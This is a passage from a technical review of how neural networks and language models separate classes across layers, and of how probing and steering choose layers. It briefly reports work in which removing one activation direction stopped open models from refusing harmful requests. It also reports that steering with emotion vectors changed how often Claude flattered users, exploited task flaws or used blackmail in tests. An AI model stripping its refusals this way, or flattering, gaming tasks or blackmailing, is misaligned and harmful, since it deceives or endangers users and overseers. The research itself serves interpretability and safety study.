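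Spread and accuracy can also move in opposite directions. In *Simplifying Neural Networks During Training*, Sciandra, Fonio and Esposito (2026) used 5% of the training images to track the ratio $S_W/S_B$ at every layer after each epoch. Relative to its value after the first epoch, the ratio tended to rise in early layers and fall in late ones. A higher ratio means more scatter within classes relative to the distance between class means, so by this measure the classes become less separate in the early layers, which build the useful features. Sciandra and colleagues instead interpret the rise as better class separability. A linear probe can ignore the additional scatter if it lies in directions that don't help distinguish the classes.

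The pattern is still useful for finding layers to remove. Sciandra and colleagues waited until the direction of change had stayed the same at every layer for 15 epochs, then cut off the late layers, attached a small classifier and continued training. The shortened networks had far fewer parameters than the full ones and about the same accuracy.

### More separation and less transfer

If late layers can separate the classes further without improving accuracy, the extra separation may have no benefit. It may even do harm, according to Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*. They trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with nine different losses, eight networks for each, and measured separation in the second-to-last layer as

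$$1 - \frac{\bar d_{\text{within}}}{\bar d_{\text{total}}}$$

Here $\bar d_{\text{within}}$ is the average cosine distance between pictures of the same class and $\bar d_{\text{total}}$ the average over all pairs of pictures. The score is 0 if the classes are completely mixed and 1 if each has shrunk to a single direction. They then kept the networks fixed and trained linear classifiers on this layer for eight other datasets. Results for five of the losses and three of the datasets (dishes, car models and pet breeds) were:

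| Loss | ImageNet accuracy | Separation | Food | Cars | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 77.0% | 0.349 | 74.6% | 60.3% | 92.0% |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy | 77.9% | 0.427 | 73.4% | 56.1% | 92.5% |
| Logit penalty | 77.7% | 0.601 | 68.1% | 48.3% | 92.3% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 0.641 | 62.0% | 36.7% | 91.1% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.845 | 39.8% | 15.3% | 84.7% |

The standard loss, softmax cross-entropy, produced the least separation and the lowest ImageNet accuracy, but the most transferable features. Across all nine losses, the rank correlation between separation and average transfer accuracy was −0.93.

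The losses differ in other ways too, so Kornblith and colleagues also varied only the temperature of the cosine softmax loss. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.04 increased ImageNet accuracy from 74.9% to 77.6% and separation from 0.236 to 0.562. Raising it further to 0.08 left ImageNet accuracy at 77.6%, but increased separation to 0.770 and reduced transfer accuracy on car models from 45.1% to 25.7%. Masarczyk and colleagues also found in 2025 that a high temperature hurt performance on unfamiliar data.

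More separation did help when the new task used the same classes, as when Kornblith and colleagues retrained only the ImageNet classifier on 40,000 pictures. This probably explains the results for pets, since 25 of the 37 breeds are also ImageNet classes. Kornblith and colleagues describe the features as overfitted to the training classes rather than to the training pictures.

The losses produced clearly different activations only in about the last third of the network. When Kornblith and colleagues trained all the layers further on the new task, the choice of loss made little difference, because this kind of training changes the late layers most. The harm therefore mainly affects people who use a network's last layers without further training.

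### Separation that reverses during training

Separation can also decrease while a network is still learning. In *Inversion dynamics of class manifolds in deep learning reveals tradeoffs underlying generalization*, Ciceri, Cassani and colleagues (2024) tracked a network with 20 hidden units as it learned to tell odd from even digits in 8,192 MNIST images. They scaled every activation vector to length 1, then measured the distance between the two class means and the radius of each class, which is the square root of its within-class spread.

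For about the first 12 to 15 epochs, the class radii shrank and the means moved apart. Then the classes expanded and their means drew closer, though they remained more separate than before training. Meanwhile, the training error kept falling.

At the turning point, the network still misclassified about 800 pictures, which Ciceri and colleagues call stragglers. About 85% of them were the same in two runs from different starting weights, compared with 9% for random sets of that size. When they removed the stragglers and retrained the network, the reversal disappeared, while removing the same number of random pictures had little effect. The reversal also disappeared when they shuffled the labels. They conclude that the network first separates the easy majority and then has to give up some of that separation to classify the difficult pictures correctly.

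Removing the stragglers also raised the test error much more than removing random pictures did, so the network with more cleanly separated classes was less accurate. The effect could reverse when the test pictures were very noisy, so some stragglers may do more harm than good.

Ciceri and colleagues found the same reversal on other datasets, but they studied small networks without convolutions and measured only the first hidden layer. They note that layers near the output behave differently. Neural collapse concerns the last layer late in training, so it is compatible with a reversal in the first hidden layer. However, Kornblith and colleagues saw a similar reversal in the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, a large network. With softmax cross-entropy, separation in that layer peaked early in training and then fell. With the other losses, it levelled off or kept rising.

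### Separation as a sign of robustness

Despite these results, Khaitan and Banerjee (2026), in *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, use class separation as a proxy for a network's robustness to unfamiliar images. They measure this separation in connections instead of activations. For each image, they multiply the weight of each connection in a layer by the activation it carries, and mark the connection as significant if the product passes a threshold. They record how often each connection is significant for each class, then compare these frequencies between classes with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if each connection is significant equally often for both classes.

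In the ImageNet network InceptionV3, the average divergence between classes was 0.008 before training and 0.365 after. A copy trained on random labels, which can only memorise its pictures, scored 0.012. Distances between the activations themselves did not identify the memorising network, where the average distance between pictures of different classes was 29.6, compared with 15.7 in the network trained on normal labels. Adjusting for scale did not help, because in both networks the average distance between classes was only about 1% larger than the average distance within classes.

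On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, toys and other stylised versions of ImageNet objects, the divergence fell in all three networks that Khaitan and Banerjee tested:

| Network | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | Share that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.365 | 0.064 | 17% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.227 | 0.078 | 34% |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.121 | 0.034 | 28% |

Khaitan and Banerjee interpret the lower scores as weaker separation on unfamiliar pictures. A useful proxy for robustness would also have to predict which network performs best on such pictures, and the table supports conflicting predictions. InceptionV3 has the highest score on ordinary pictures but loses the largest share of it on stylised ones. Khaitan and Banerjee do not compare the scores or the losses with the networks' accuracy on ImageNet-R, which would show whether either predicts robustness. They also expected robust networks to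 use connections more consistently within each class, but their measure of inconsistency rose during normal training, from 0.04 to 0.30 in InceptionV3.

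## Mean differences across the layers of language models, since 2023

A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Its training has no classes such as true and false or joyful and sad, so researchers who want to know where the model separates them must supply a group of texts for each class. They average the activations for each group at every layer and subtract one average from the other. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (Henry, 2026) cites two early examples. In 2023, Zou and colleagues used contrasting texts to find directions for honesty, morality and power-seeking, and Marks and Tegmark later studied true and false statements. Many researchers use the layer profile to choose the single best layer for detecting the concept or trying to change the model's behaviour.

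### Pairs of texts and the residual stream

Today's large language models are transformers, which have one vector for each token of the text, called the residual stream at that token. Each layer adds its output to these vectors, and the vector after the last layer determines the next token. The residual stream therefore has the same coordinates at every layer, unlike an image network, where the third filter in one layer is unrelated to the third filter in the next. This lets researchers compare mean differences across layers by direction as well as size.

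The texts often come in pairs that match in everything except the concept. For sentiment, a pair might be "I liked this film" and "I hated this film". With $K$ pairs $(x_i^+, x_i^-)$, the mean difference at layer $\ell$ and its direction are

$$d^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(h^{(\ell)}(x_i^+) - h^{(\ell)}(x_i^-)\right) \qquad\qquad u^{(\ell)} = \frac{d^{(\ell)}}{\|d^{(\ell)}\|}$$

Averaging the two groups separately and subtracting the means gives the same $d$. Pairing helps because both groups then cover the same subjects, so a difference between films and restaurants can't be mistaken for a difference in sentiment. But if the positive texts are also longer, length becomes part of the mean difference.

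A text of 50 tokens has 50 vectors at each layer, so the researcher also has to choose which ones to compare. Henry uses the last token's vector, while other researchers average the vectors over all or part of the text.

### Growing norms and very large coordinates

Every layer adds to the residual stream, so its norm tends to grow with depth. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, *Selective Steering* (2026) found that the norm grew quickly in early layers, levelled off in the middle and rose sharply near the output. Harmful and harmless prompts had similar norms, so the growth did not separate the two classes, though it can still increase the distance between their means. Most transformers rescale the vector before each layer uses it, so a difference between means does not affect later layers more just because the norm is larger.

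A few coordinates or directions also vary far more than the rest. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) studied five emotions in models that process text, sound and images. One or two directions dominated all the class means, and assigning each input to the nearest mean was right only 24–40% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. After they whitened the activations (rescaled and rotated them so that all directions vary equally), the same rule was right more than 90% of the time. The original activations therefore contained the information about emotion, but the largest directions dominated the raw distances used to find the nearest mean.

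This invented example shows how both effects change a layer profile. The stream has 1,000 ordinary coordinates and one very large one, which has the same mean in both classes.

| | Layer 10 | Layer 20 | Layer 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between class means | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Standard deviation of each ordinary coordinate | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Standard deviation of the large coordinate | 10 | 60 | 40 |
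| Distance divided by the root of the within-class spread | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| The same without the large coordinate | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

The distance between the class means is largest at layer 30, although the activations there are just those of layer 10 multiplied by four. Dividing the distance by the spread corrects for this scaling, but the resulting ratio is flat across layers because one large coordinate dominates the spread at layer 20. Without that coordinate, the ratio is highest at layer 20. A linear probe would also do best there, since the class means are 8 standard deviations apart along the line that joins them, compared with 4 at layers 10 and 30.

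The large coordinate also makes the mean difference less accurate. With 250 texts per class, chance alone would typically make the two averages of that coordinate at layer 20 differ by about 5, while the true distance between the class means is 8.

### Correct and incorrect solutions

In *CLUE*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to recognise correct solutions to maths problems from a model's activations. They used models that write out their reasoning between two markers before answering. At every layer, they subtracted the vector at the start marker from the vector at the end marker to get the change over the reasoning. They averaged these changes separately over 10,000 correct and 10,000 incorrect solutions and measured the straight-line distance between the two averages.

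The distance rose with depth and typically peaked in the final layers. Liang and colleagues conclude that deeper layers encode correctness more clearly, but they did not correct for scale, and a growing norm could produce the same curve. Their two-dimensional plots are better evidence because multiplying a layer by a constant doesn't change how much the classes overlap. Correct and incorrect solutions overlapped in early layers and formed compact groups in the last ones. However, the plots show only the two directions with the most variation, so they could miss separation in early layers.

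Liang and colleagues also used the class means to classify new solutions as correct or incorrect. They averaged a solution's distance to each class mean over all layers and chose the nearer class, so layers with large norms counted most. The classifier correctly classified 80.9% of Nemotron-1.5B's solutions to the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. The model solved 45.0% of the problems on average, so calling every solution incorrect would have been right 55% of the time. For Polaris-4B, the classifier was right 81.1% of the time, barely more than the 79.2% from calling every solution correct.

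Correct solutions come more often from easy problems, so the mean difference may partly measure difficulty. Comparing solutions to the same problem avoids this. Liang and colleagues took 64 solutions to each problem and chose the one closest to the average for correct solutions. With Nemotron on the 2024 AIME, this raised accuracy from 45.0% for a random solution to 66.7%. With Polaris on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same method lowered accuracy from 55.2% to 52.5%. The mean difference therefore contains information about correctness beyond difficulty, but this doesn't always carry over from mathematics to other subjects.

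### A late layer chosen by three scores

In *Answer Probing-Guided Search for Diverse Solution Exploration of LLMs*, Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers to make 24. They chose 204 puzzles with at least four different solutions and treated each solution as a class. Expressions that differed only in form, such as 7 × 5 − 10 − 1 and 7 × 5 − (10 + 1), belonged to the same class. For each puzzle, they collected 512 responses from Qwen3-8B, a model with 36 layers, and averaged the activations over the tokens of the final answer.

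One study compared layers by the average distance between class means, the smallest distance between any two class means, and the silhouette score. It chose layer 32, which did well on all three. The agreement among the three scores is weaker evidence than it seems, because the first two are raw distances and both rise if the norm of the activations grows. The silhouette score does not rise with the norm, so it is better evidence for a late layer.

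The separation depended strongly on which tokens the activations were averaged over. Fang and colleagues tested how well the similarity between two responses predicted whether they contained the same solution. They used the AUROC, the probability that a random pair with the same solution is more similar than a random pair with different solutions, where guessing gives 0.5. At layer 32, the AUROC was 0.92 for activations averaged over the answer and 0.58 for activations averaged over the whole response. A separate model that received only the text of the answer reached 0.95, so much of the separation at layer 32 may come from the numbers and symbols in the answer.

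### A peak in the middle layers

In *StateSwap*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models each multiple-choice question twice, once for the correct option and once for the incorrect ones. Both prompts ended in a new token that had no meaning to the model, and Gao and colleagues compared the activations at that token. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the activations from the two kinds of prompt were mixed in early layers, clearly separate in the middle layers and less separate towards the end.

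They split each activation vector into overlapping blocks of coordinates and reduced each block to one number, by projecting it onto a random direction or onto the mean difference. For each block they then calculated the paired version of Cohen's d, a standard measure of effect size:

$$d_{\text{paired}} = \frac{\text{mean of } \Delta_i}{\text{standard deviation of } \Delta_i}$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the difference between the two prompts for question $i$. The score for a layer is the average of the largest absolute values among its blocks. Taking the largest values would produce a positive score even for meaningless labels, so Gao and colleagues repeated the calculation with shuffled labels. Those scores were consistently low, with no peak in the middle layers.

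Like the ratio $R$, this measure doesn't depend on the scale of the layer, but it ignores differences between questions. Suppose three questions give values of 10, 20 and 30 with one prompt and 11, 22 and 33 with the other. The differences are 1, 2 and 3, so the paired score is 2. But the two classes overlap almost completely, because their means differ by only 2 and each has a standard deviation of 10 or more. A layer can therefore have a high paired score even if nobody could tell from a single activation which prompt produced it.

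The fall in late layers may be specific to Qwen. In GLM-4-9B, the same procedure selected layer 21 through the last layer, 40. The pattern across layers also depends on which groups of prompts are compared. When Gao and colleagues compared Chinese with English instructions, the two groups were easy to distinguish from early to late layers, probably because their words and grammar differ throughout. Prompts that asked for a direct answer and prompts that asked for reasoning first differed most in the middle and late layers.

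### Separation before alignment with the vocabulary

A model can separate two classes without using the difference in its answer. To choose the next token, it multiplies the final vector $h$ by an output vector $e$ for every token in its vocabulary and picks the token with the largest product. Whether it prefers "positive" to "negative" therefore depends only on

$$(e_{\text{positive}} - e_{\text{negative}}) \cdot h$$

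Suppose positive texts are at (5, 0), negative texts are at (−5, 0), and the difference between the two words' output vectors is (0, 1). A linear probe can separate the texts perfectly, but each text's dot product with that difference is zero, so the model scores both words equally.

Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*, measured separability and alignment at every layer. They tested seven models, mainly Llama2-70B, on six text-classification datasets, usually with eight solved examples in the prompt. Separability was the accuracy of a linear classifier on held-out texts. Alignment was how far the classes differed along the line between the output vectors of their labels. One version of the alignment measure projects the difference between the class means onto this line and divides it by the variance along it.

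Separability rose quickly in the early layers and then levelled off, while alignment stayed low at first and rose sharply later. In one film-review dataset, the main directions in the activations of layer 20 corresponded to irrelevant words, but in layer 21 "negative" was the second most likely word. Alignment fell slightly in the last few layers, which reintroduced words unrelated to the task.

Without examples in the prompt, the classes were almost as separable, but accuracy was about 80 percentage points lower. The examples therefore mainly aligned an existing difference with the label words. Yang and colleagues also switched off different kinds of attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. Switching off the tenth of heads that attend most to the preceding token greatly reduced separability and lowered accuracy from 80.6% to 33.1%. Switching off the tenth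 that best copy labels from the examples left separability mostly intact but lowered accuracy to 2.5%. Switching off the same number of heads at random left accuracy at 79.1%.

Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Gated Associative Retrieval*, found the same order of separation and alignment in Llama-3-8B. They also averaged the difference between activations with and without examples in the prompt. Adding this single vector to the activations for a prompt without examples, and applying the output vectors directly, gave up to about 86% accuracy on film reviews, compared with about 95% for the full model with examples.

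The plateau in separability is compatible with the rising distances in CLUE, just as probe accuracy in image networks could level off while the classes kept moving apart.

### Concept Allocation Zones

Henry measured layer profiles for 35 language models from eight families, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. The seven concepts were credibility, certainty, causation, temporal order, sentiment, negation and moral valence. For each, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 250 pairs of texts. Henry's separation score for each layer is the square root of the ratio $R$ from the first section:

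$$S = \sqrt{R} = \frac{\|d\|}{\sqrt{S_W}}$$

It corrects for the growth of the residual stream but not for a few very large coordinates. Henry acknowledges that a classifier could therefore separate the texts better at one layer than at another with the same $S$.

Researchers usually treat the layer where $S$ is highest as the best one. Henry argues that this discards much of the profile, because $S$ often peaks at several layers. Henry's method keeps every peak that rises above the surrounding curve by at least 0.5% of the maximum, merges neighbouring peaks if the valley between them is very shallow, and divides the curve at the lowest points of the remaining valleys. Each segment is called a Concept Allocation Zone, and every layer belongs to one.

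On average, each concept had 2.20 zones per model. In Pythia-1.4B, for example, temporal order had one peak at 17% of the depth and another at 50%. In GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers, credibility peaked at layers 9 and 45. A score then grades how conspicuous each zone is:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{prominence}}{\bar S}\left(1 + \frac{C_{\text{peak}}}{\bar C}\right)\sqrt{\frac{\text{width}}{N}}$$

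Prominence is the height of the peak above the higher of its two valleys, $\bar S$ is the average separation over all $N$ layers, and $C$ is the share of the total variance that lies along a single direction. Suppose a peak has a prominence of 0.2 and an average $C$, the average separation is 0.5, and the zone covers a quarter of the layers. The zone's score is then 0.4 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.4. Henry reports that removing the concept's direction had almost no effect in some high-scoring early zones but reduced separation by about 30% in some deeper zones with lower scores, so the score does not measure how much a zone matters.

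The number of peaks depends on the threshold. In GPT-2-XL, a threshold of 10% gives one zone for each of the seven concepts, and a threshold of 0.5% gives ten zones in total. In that model, all the evidence that a concept can have several peaks comes from small bumps in the curve.

Where a concept had two clear peaks, the mean differences at the two depths pointed in quite different directions. Their average cosine ranged from 0.12 to 0.41 depending on the concept, equivalent to angles of 83° to 66°. Neither direction resembled the model's vectors for related words, and the early and late peaks did not differ in this respect. Henry had expected the early peak to reflect individual words and the late one to reflect the meaning of the whole text.

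### Failed predictions and withdrawn claims

Henry published seven predictions before running the full analysis, and none was confirmed. One was that removing the direction in the middle of a zone would suppress the concept most with the least damage to unrelated text. In Pythia, GPT-2 and OPT models, removal worked about equally well at all later layers and did the least damage near the output, so the best place to intervene was after the zone. The choice of layer mattered more in Qwen and Gemma models. It is unclear why, because these models are also newer and differ in design.

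Another prediction was that concepts would peak in the same order in different models. Henry measured this with a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The median was 0.47 in the first version of the paper, from May 2026, and 0.05 in the second, from August. Using each concept's tallest peak instead of its highest-scoring zone raises the second figure to 0.43. When profiles have several peaks, a result about a concept's depth can depend on which peak the researcher counts.

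The second version also withdrew or weakened several other claims:

- The first version reported that zones at matching depths in different models correspond to each other. Henry now leaves this question to later work.
- It described an abrupt switch between the early and late directions of a concept. The direction may instead turn gradually.
- It suggested that a profile predicts whether the choice of layer matters in a model. Henry has not tested this on new models.
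- It made a claim about how instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, changes the depth of concepts. Henry had not done a systematic comparison.

After Henry rebuilt the data with the full 250 pairs per concept, the average number of zones fell from 3.4 to 2.20. The main credibility peak in GPT-2-XL moved from layer 29 to layer 45, or from 60% to 94% of the depth, so a researcher who used the profile to choose a layer would have chosen a very different one after the correction.

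The texts also affect the result. In a comparison on four models, using pairs written by 14 different models shifted the peaks by a median of 9.4 percentage points of depth. Human raters judged the pairs for most concepts to be good, but found none of the ten moral valence pairs they checked to be clean. Those pairs contrasted morally good texts with morally bad ones instead of texts about morality with neutral ones, so their mean difference measures whether a text is morally good or bad, not whether it is about morality.

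### Directions that turn with depth

In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) measured how far the mean difference turns within a concept's main zone. Across 29 models and 17 concepts, the average cosine between the directions at the start and end of the zone was 0.285, an angle of about 73°. Estimation error alone gave a cosine of 0.970, so it could not explain the turn. A direction from one layer may therefore work poorly at another, even if both layers separate the texts well.

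Henry suggested taking the direction after it has stopped turning, just past the end of a zone. This did better than taking it at the peak in 341 of 493 combinations of model and concept. But when Henry compared these layers with others at a similar depth, they did better in only 263 combinations (53%), about what chance would give, so the advantage came from using later layers, not from waiting for the direction to settle.

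### Adding and removing a mean difference

To test whether a model uses a direction, researchers add it to the residual stream or remove it while the model is running:

$$\text{adding: } h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,u \qquad\qquad \text{removing: } h \leftarrow h - (u \cdot h)\,u$$

For example, removing the direction (0.6, 0.8) from the vector (2, 1) leaves (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to that direction. This ablates a direction instead of a single filter. Adding a direction, usually called steering, can also show whether that direction is enough to produce a behaviour.

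Henry summarises a well-known case in which Arditi and colleagues (2024) removed a single direction from 13 open models. The models stopped refusing harmful requests, with little effect on their other abilities.

Henry also describes *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), in which Sofroniew and colleagues studied 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. To get a vector for each emotion, they averaged the activations over stories about it and subtracted the average over all emotions. This is the same calculation as a Neuron Activation Profile with the average of the group averages as its baseline. Similar emotions had similar vectors, and the main differences were between pleasant and unpleasant emotions and between calm and excited ones. This arrangement was stable from the early-middle to the late layers. Adding the vectors to the activations changed the model's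 behaviour, including how often it flattered users, exploited flaws in its tasks or used blackmail in tests. The stable arrangement is consistent with Henry's finding that directions turn across layers, because all the vectors could turn together and keep the same angles between them.

Gao and colleagues replaced the whole activation instead of adding a direction. For each question, they swapped the vectors at the added token between the two prompts, at the middle layers of Qwen and the late layers of GLM. Accuracy rose in all eight comparisons, by 0.9 to 4.4 percentage points. Random vectors changed the responses much more, so the effect depended on the content of the swapped vector.

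Removing a direction gives weaker evidence if the researcher measures only the separation. Removal by definition makes the class means equal along that direction at the chosen layer, so only the effects on later layers or on the output are informative. In Henry's companion study of turning directions, removing the concept's direction reduced separation by 66.3% on average, compared with 0.07% for a random direction. But Henry also reports a small test of the models' predictions, in which removing the direction at a peak had no more effect than removing it at comparable layers elsewhere.

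A direction found by training can be more effective than a mean difference. *What's in a Name?* (2026) studied how models guess what a drug name means from its parts. At layer 8, adding the mean difference changed the answer in 30% of cases, while adding the trained direction changed it in 76%. The trained direction from layer 23 had almost no effect.

### Layers for reading and layers for steering

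Wang and colleagues tested whether the layer with the best probe is also the best layer for steering. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a probe trained on emotions in sounds or pictures worked best on text at the last of the 28 layers, which they number 27. They computed a direction for joy by taking the difference between activations on joyful and neutral inputs and removing the two directions in which the activations varied most. They added this direction while the model answered 30 neutral prompts, and a separate classifier rated how joyful the answers were from 0 to 1.

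| Layers where they added joy | Change in joy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 | 0.549 | 0.393 to 0.693 |
| 18 | 0.152 | −0.004 to 0.313 |
| 27 | 0.021 | −0.078 to 0.128 |

They report that steering in four middle-to-late layers had 26 times the effect of steering at the single best layer for the probe. Layer 18 alone had about seven times the effect of layer 27, but the intervals overlap, so this ratio is imprecise. The best layer for the probe was almost useless for steering, since a random direction there had the same effect. Across three models, the best layer for steering was between 48% and 74% of the depth, while the best layer for the probe ranged from 29% to 100%.

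One reason for the gap is that no later layers process a change at the last layer, so it can affect the answer only through the output vectors. A change at an early layer can disappear before it reaches the output. When *Stories in Space* (2026) added a direction at a single layer, the effect faded within a few layers and the model's behaviour did not change. Adding the direction over a range of layers made the effect last through to the output.

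The mean difference can also contain features that later layers don't use. Suppose later layers use only the second of two coordinates, and each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 within a class. The mean difference is (3, 1) at one layer and (0.5, 1) at another. The first layer separates the classes better, with an $S$ of 2.24 compared with 0.79. But adding a vector of length 1 along the mean difference moves the second coordinate by 0.32 at the first layer and 0.89 at the second layer, so steering is nearly three times as effective at the layer with the lower $S$.

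In many models, the best layer for a probe is also poorly defined. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tested probes on PopQA, a set of factual questions. The AUROC stayed within 0.01 of its maximum from three-eighths of the depth upwards in a LLaMA and a Qwen model, and within 0.03 over the same range in a Gemma model. When layers score this closely, small errors can decide which one ranks first, even if steering works much better at some layers than at others.

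The layers that best separate the classes are sometimes also the best layers for steering. *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance* (2026) trained probes to distinguish reasoning that makes progress from reasoning that doesn't. In four Qwen3 models, both the probes and steering worked best at 60% to 80% of the model's depth, close to the range that Wang and colleagues found for steering.

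*Steering Without Breaking* (2026) found a gap between the best layers for probing and for steering in one diffusion language model, MDLM, but not in another, SEDD. Diffusion language models produce a text by repeatedly refining all of it instead of writing one token after another. In MDLM, the probe was best at layer 8, but steering worked best at layers 5 to 7. In SEDD, steering at layers 8 to 10 changed the share of texts with the intended property by 90.8 percentage points, compared with 38.8 at layers 5 to 7. The study suggests that the models differ because of how they were trained.

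Separation helps predict which behaviours a researcher can change by steering. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compared 36 datasets and found that steering was more reliable on those whose positive and negative examples were further apart along the mean difference, relative to their spread. This result compares behaviours, not layers, so it doesn't show that the most separable layer is the best one for steering a given behaviour.

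## Testing a profile against chance, scale and sample size

A layer profile can have a peak where the network does nothing to separate the classes. Class means calculated from a limited number of inputs differ even if the true means are the same. This chance difference is larger at some layers than at others, so it can create a peak or move one.

### The bias from small samples

Each sample mean is the true class mean plus an error $e$, so the measured mean difference is

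$$\hat d = d + e_{\text{cat}} - e_{\text{dog}}$$

Over many samples the errors average zero, and those of the two classes are independent. In the squared length of $\hat d$, all products of an error with something else therefore average out. The squared length of each error does not. It averages $T/N$, where $N$ is the number of inputs in the class and $T$ is the class's total variance, summed over all units:

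$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat d\|^2 = \|d\|^2 + \frac{T_{\text{cat}}}{N_{\text{cat}}} + \frac{T_{\text{dog}}}{N_{\text{dog}}}$$

*Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity* (Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues, 2020) derives the equivalent result for brain recordings, where the error comes from measurement noise. In a network, it comes from the choice of inputs.

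With 50 inputs per class, a layer of 4,096 units, each with a variance of 1, can appear to separate two classes that don't differ at all. The expected squared distance between the class means is 4,096/50 + 4,096/50 = 163.84, so they appear about 12.8 apart. In a layer with only 256 such units and a true distance of 10, they appear about 10.5 apart. The profile would therefore peak at the wide layer, even though only the narrow one separates the classes. With 5,000 inputs per class, the chance distance in the wide layer would still be 1.28. Activations in a transformer tend to grow with depth, and the chance distance can grow with them.

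*On the distribution of cross-validated Mahalanobis distances* (2016) describes the same difficulty in comparing brain regions with different noise levels. Unequal group sizes also distort comparisons. FairFace, for example, has few faces of people over 70. The chance distance in the wide layer rises from 12.8 to 22.2 when one class has 10 inputs and the other has 50.

Dividing by the spread helps with some scores but not others. For two classes of equal size, the bias adds about $2/N$ to the ratio $R$, or 0.04 here, whatever the width of the layer, so it can't create a peak in $R$ by itself. The ratio $D$ from the work on neural collapse is more vulnerable because it uses only the variance along the line between the class means. In the wide layer with no true difference, the sample means are 12.8 standard deviations apart along that line. $D$ would be about 0.02, which normally indicates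 almost perfect separation, and all 100 inputs would lie closer to their own class mean than to the other. But the nearest-mean rule would classify only half of new inputs correctly. Linear probes can mislead in the same way, as in Krug and Stober's study of 126 demographic groups.

### Multiplying two independent halves

To remove the bias from the distance, a researcher can split the inputs of each class at random into two halves, calculate the mean difference in each half, and take the dot product of the two results:

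$$\hat d_1 \cdot \hat d_2$$

The errors in the two halves are independent, so their products average zero and the expected value of the corrected squared distance is exactly $\|d\|^2$. In the layer with 4,096 units, the corrected value scatters around 0 with a standard deviation of about 5 if the classes don't differ. If the true distance is 5, it scatters around 25 with a similar standard deviation. The uncorrected squared distances would average 164 and 189 in these two cases, which correspond to distances of 12.8 and 13.7. The corrected value can be negative, so the profile should show the squared distance rather than its square root.

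The correction makes the estimate less precise. Diedrichsen and colleagues show that with two halves and no true difference, the corrected estimate has twice the variance of the uncorrected one. With $M$ parts instead of two, the factor is $M/(M-1)$, or 1.11 for ten parts. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* describes averaging the product over different splits. The halves must be independent, so two recordings of the same speaker, or the two texts of a matched pair, belong in the same half.

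### The top of a ranking

Ranking filters adds a second error. In the same layer, each entry of the mean difference has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{50}+\tfrac{1}{50}} = 0.2$$

Among 4,096 independent filters with no true difference, the largest measured difference is typically about 0.75 in absolute value, because so many draws from a bell curve usually include one nearly four standard errors from zero. Tested by itself, this filter would have a p-value of about 0.0002, meaning that a single filter with no true difference would show one this large in only about 1 in 5,000 samples. The tenth-largest difference would be about 0.6. A filter with a true difference of 0.5 would typically rank behind about 50 filters with no true difference.

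The remedy is to rank the filters on one part of the data and measure their differences on another. A filter that ranked high only by chance has an expected difference of zero in the second part.

In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues call selecting and measuring on the same data "double dipping" and show how badly it can distort results. In their example, people in a brain scanner looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The analysis first used all the data to select the points in the brain that responded differently to any two conditions, and then divided the data into a training half and a test half. A classifier using the selected points appeared to identify both the kind of object a person saw and the judgement the person was making, each with over 90% accuracy. It did equally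 well when the researchers replaced the recordings with random numbers.

When the selection was independent of the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to 50%, which is chance. On the real recordings, accuracy for the judgement also fell to chance, while accuracy for the kind of object fell to about 75%. Splitting the data after the selection is therefore too late. Kriegeskorte and colleagues checked 134 brain-scanning papers published in five leading journals in 2008 and found that 42% contained at least one analysis in which the selection was not independent of the test data.

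### The highest layer

Reporting the peak of a layer profile also introduces selection bias, because the highest of many noisy values tends to be too high. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) studies this bias in comparisons between networks, where researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the highest similarity score. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so deeper networks can appear more similar by chance alone. Wider networks can too, because the chance level of many similarity scores grows with the ratio of units to inputs.

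They correct for both by shuffling the data so that the inputs to the two networks no longer match, then repeating the whole analysis, including the search for the highest score. Earlier studies had reported that vision and language models become more alike as they grow. After the correction, this trend largely disappeared for scores that depend on the overall arrangement of the activations, but significant similarity remained for scores based only on which inputs are each other's nearest neighbours.

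The same method works for a layer profile. The researcher shuffles the class labels, recalculates the score at every layer with the same shuffled labels, and records the highest score. After many repetitions, the recorded scores show how high a peak can get by chance.

### Separation by random layers

Shuffling the labels shows what score a layer would get for meaningless groups, but not whether training produced the separation. The classes may already differ at the input, and even layers with random weights can make them easier to separate, as Xu and colleagues proved for classes in flat subspaces.

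The filter in the earlier example outputs 0 or 2 for cats and 1 for dogs. Among many random units with a rectifier, some respond only to values above 1.5 and others only to values below 0.5. The sum of one unit of each kind is positive for every cat and zero for every dog.

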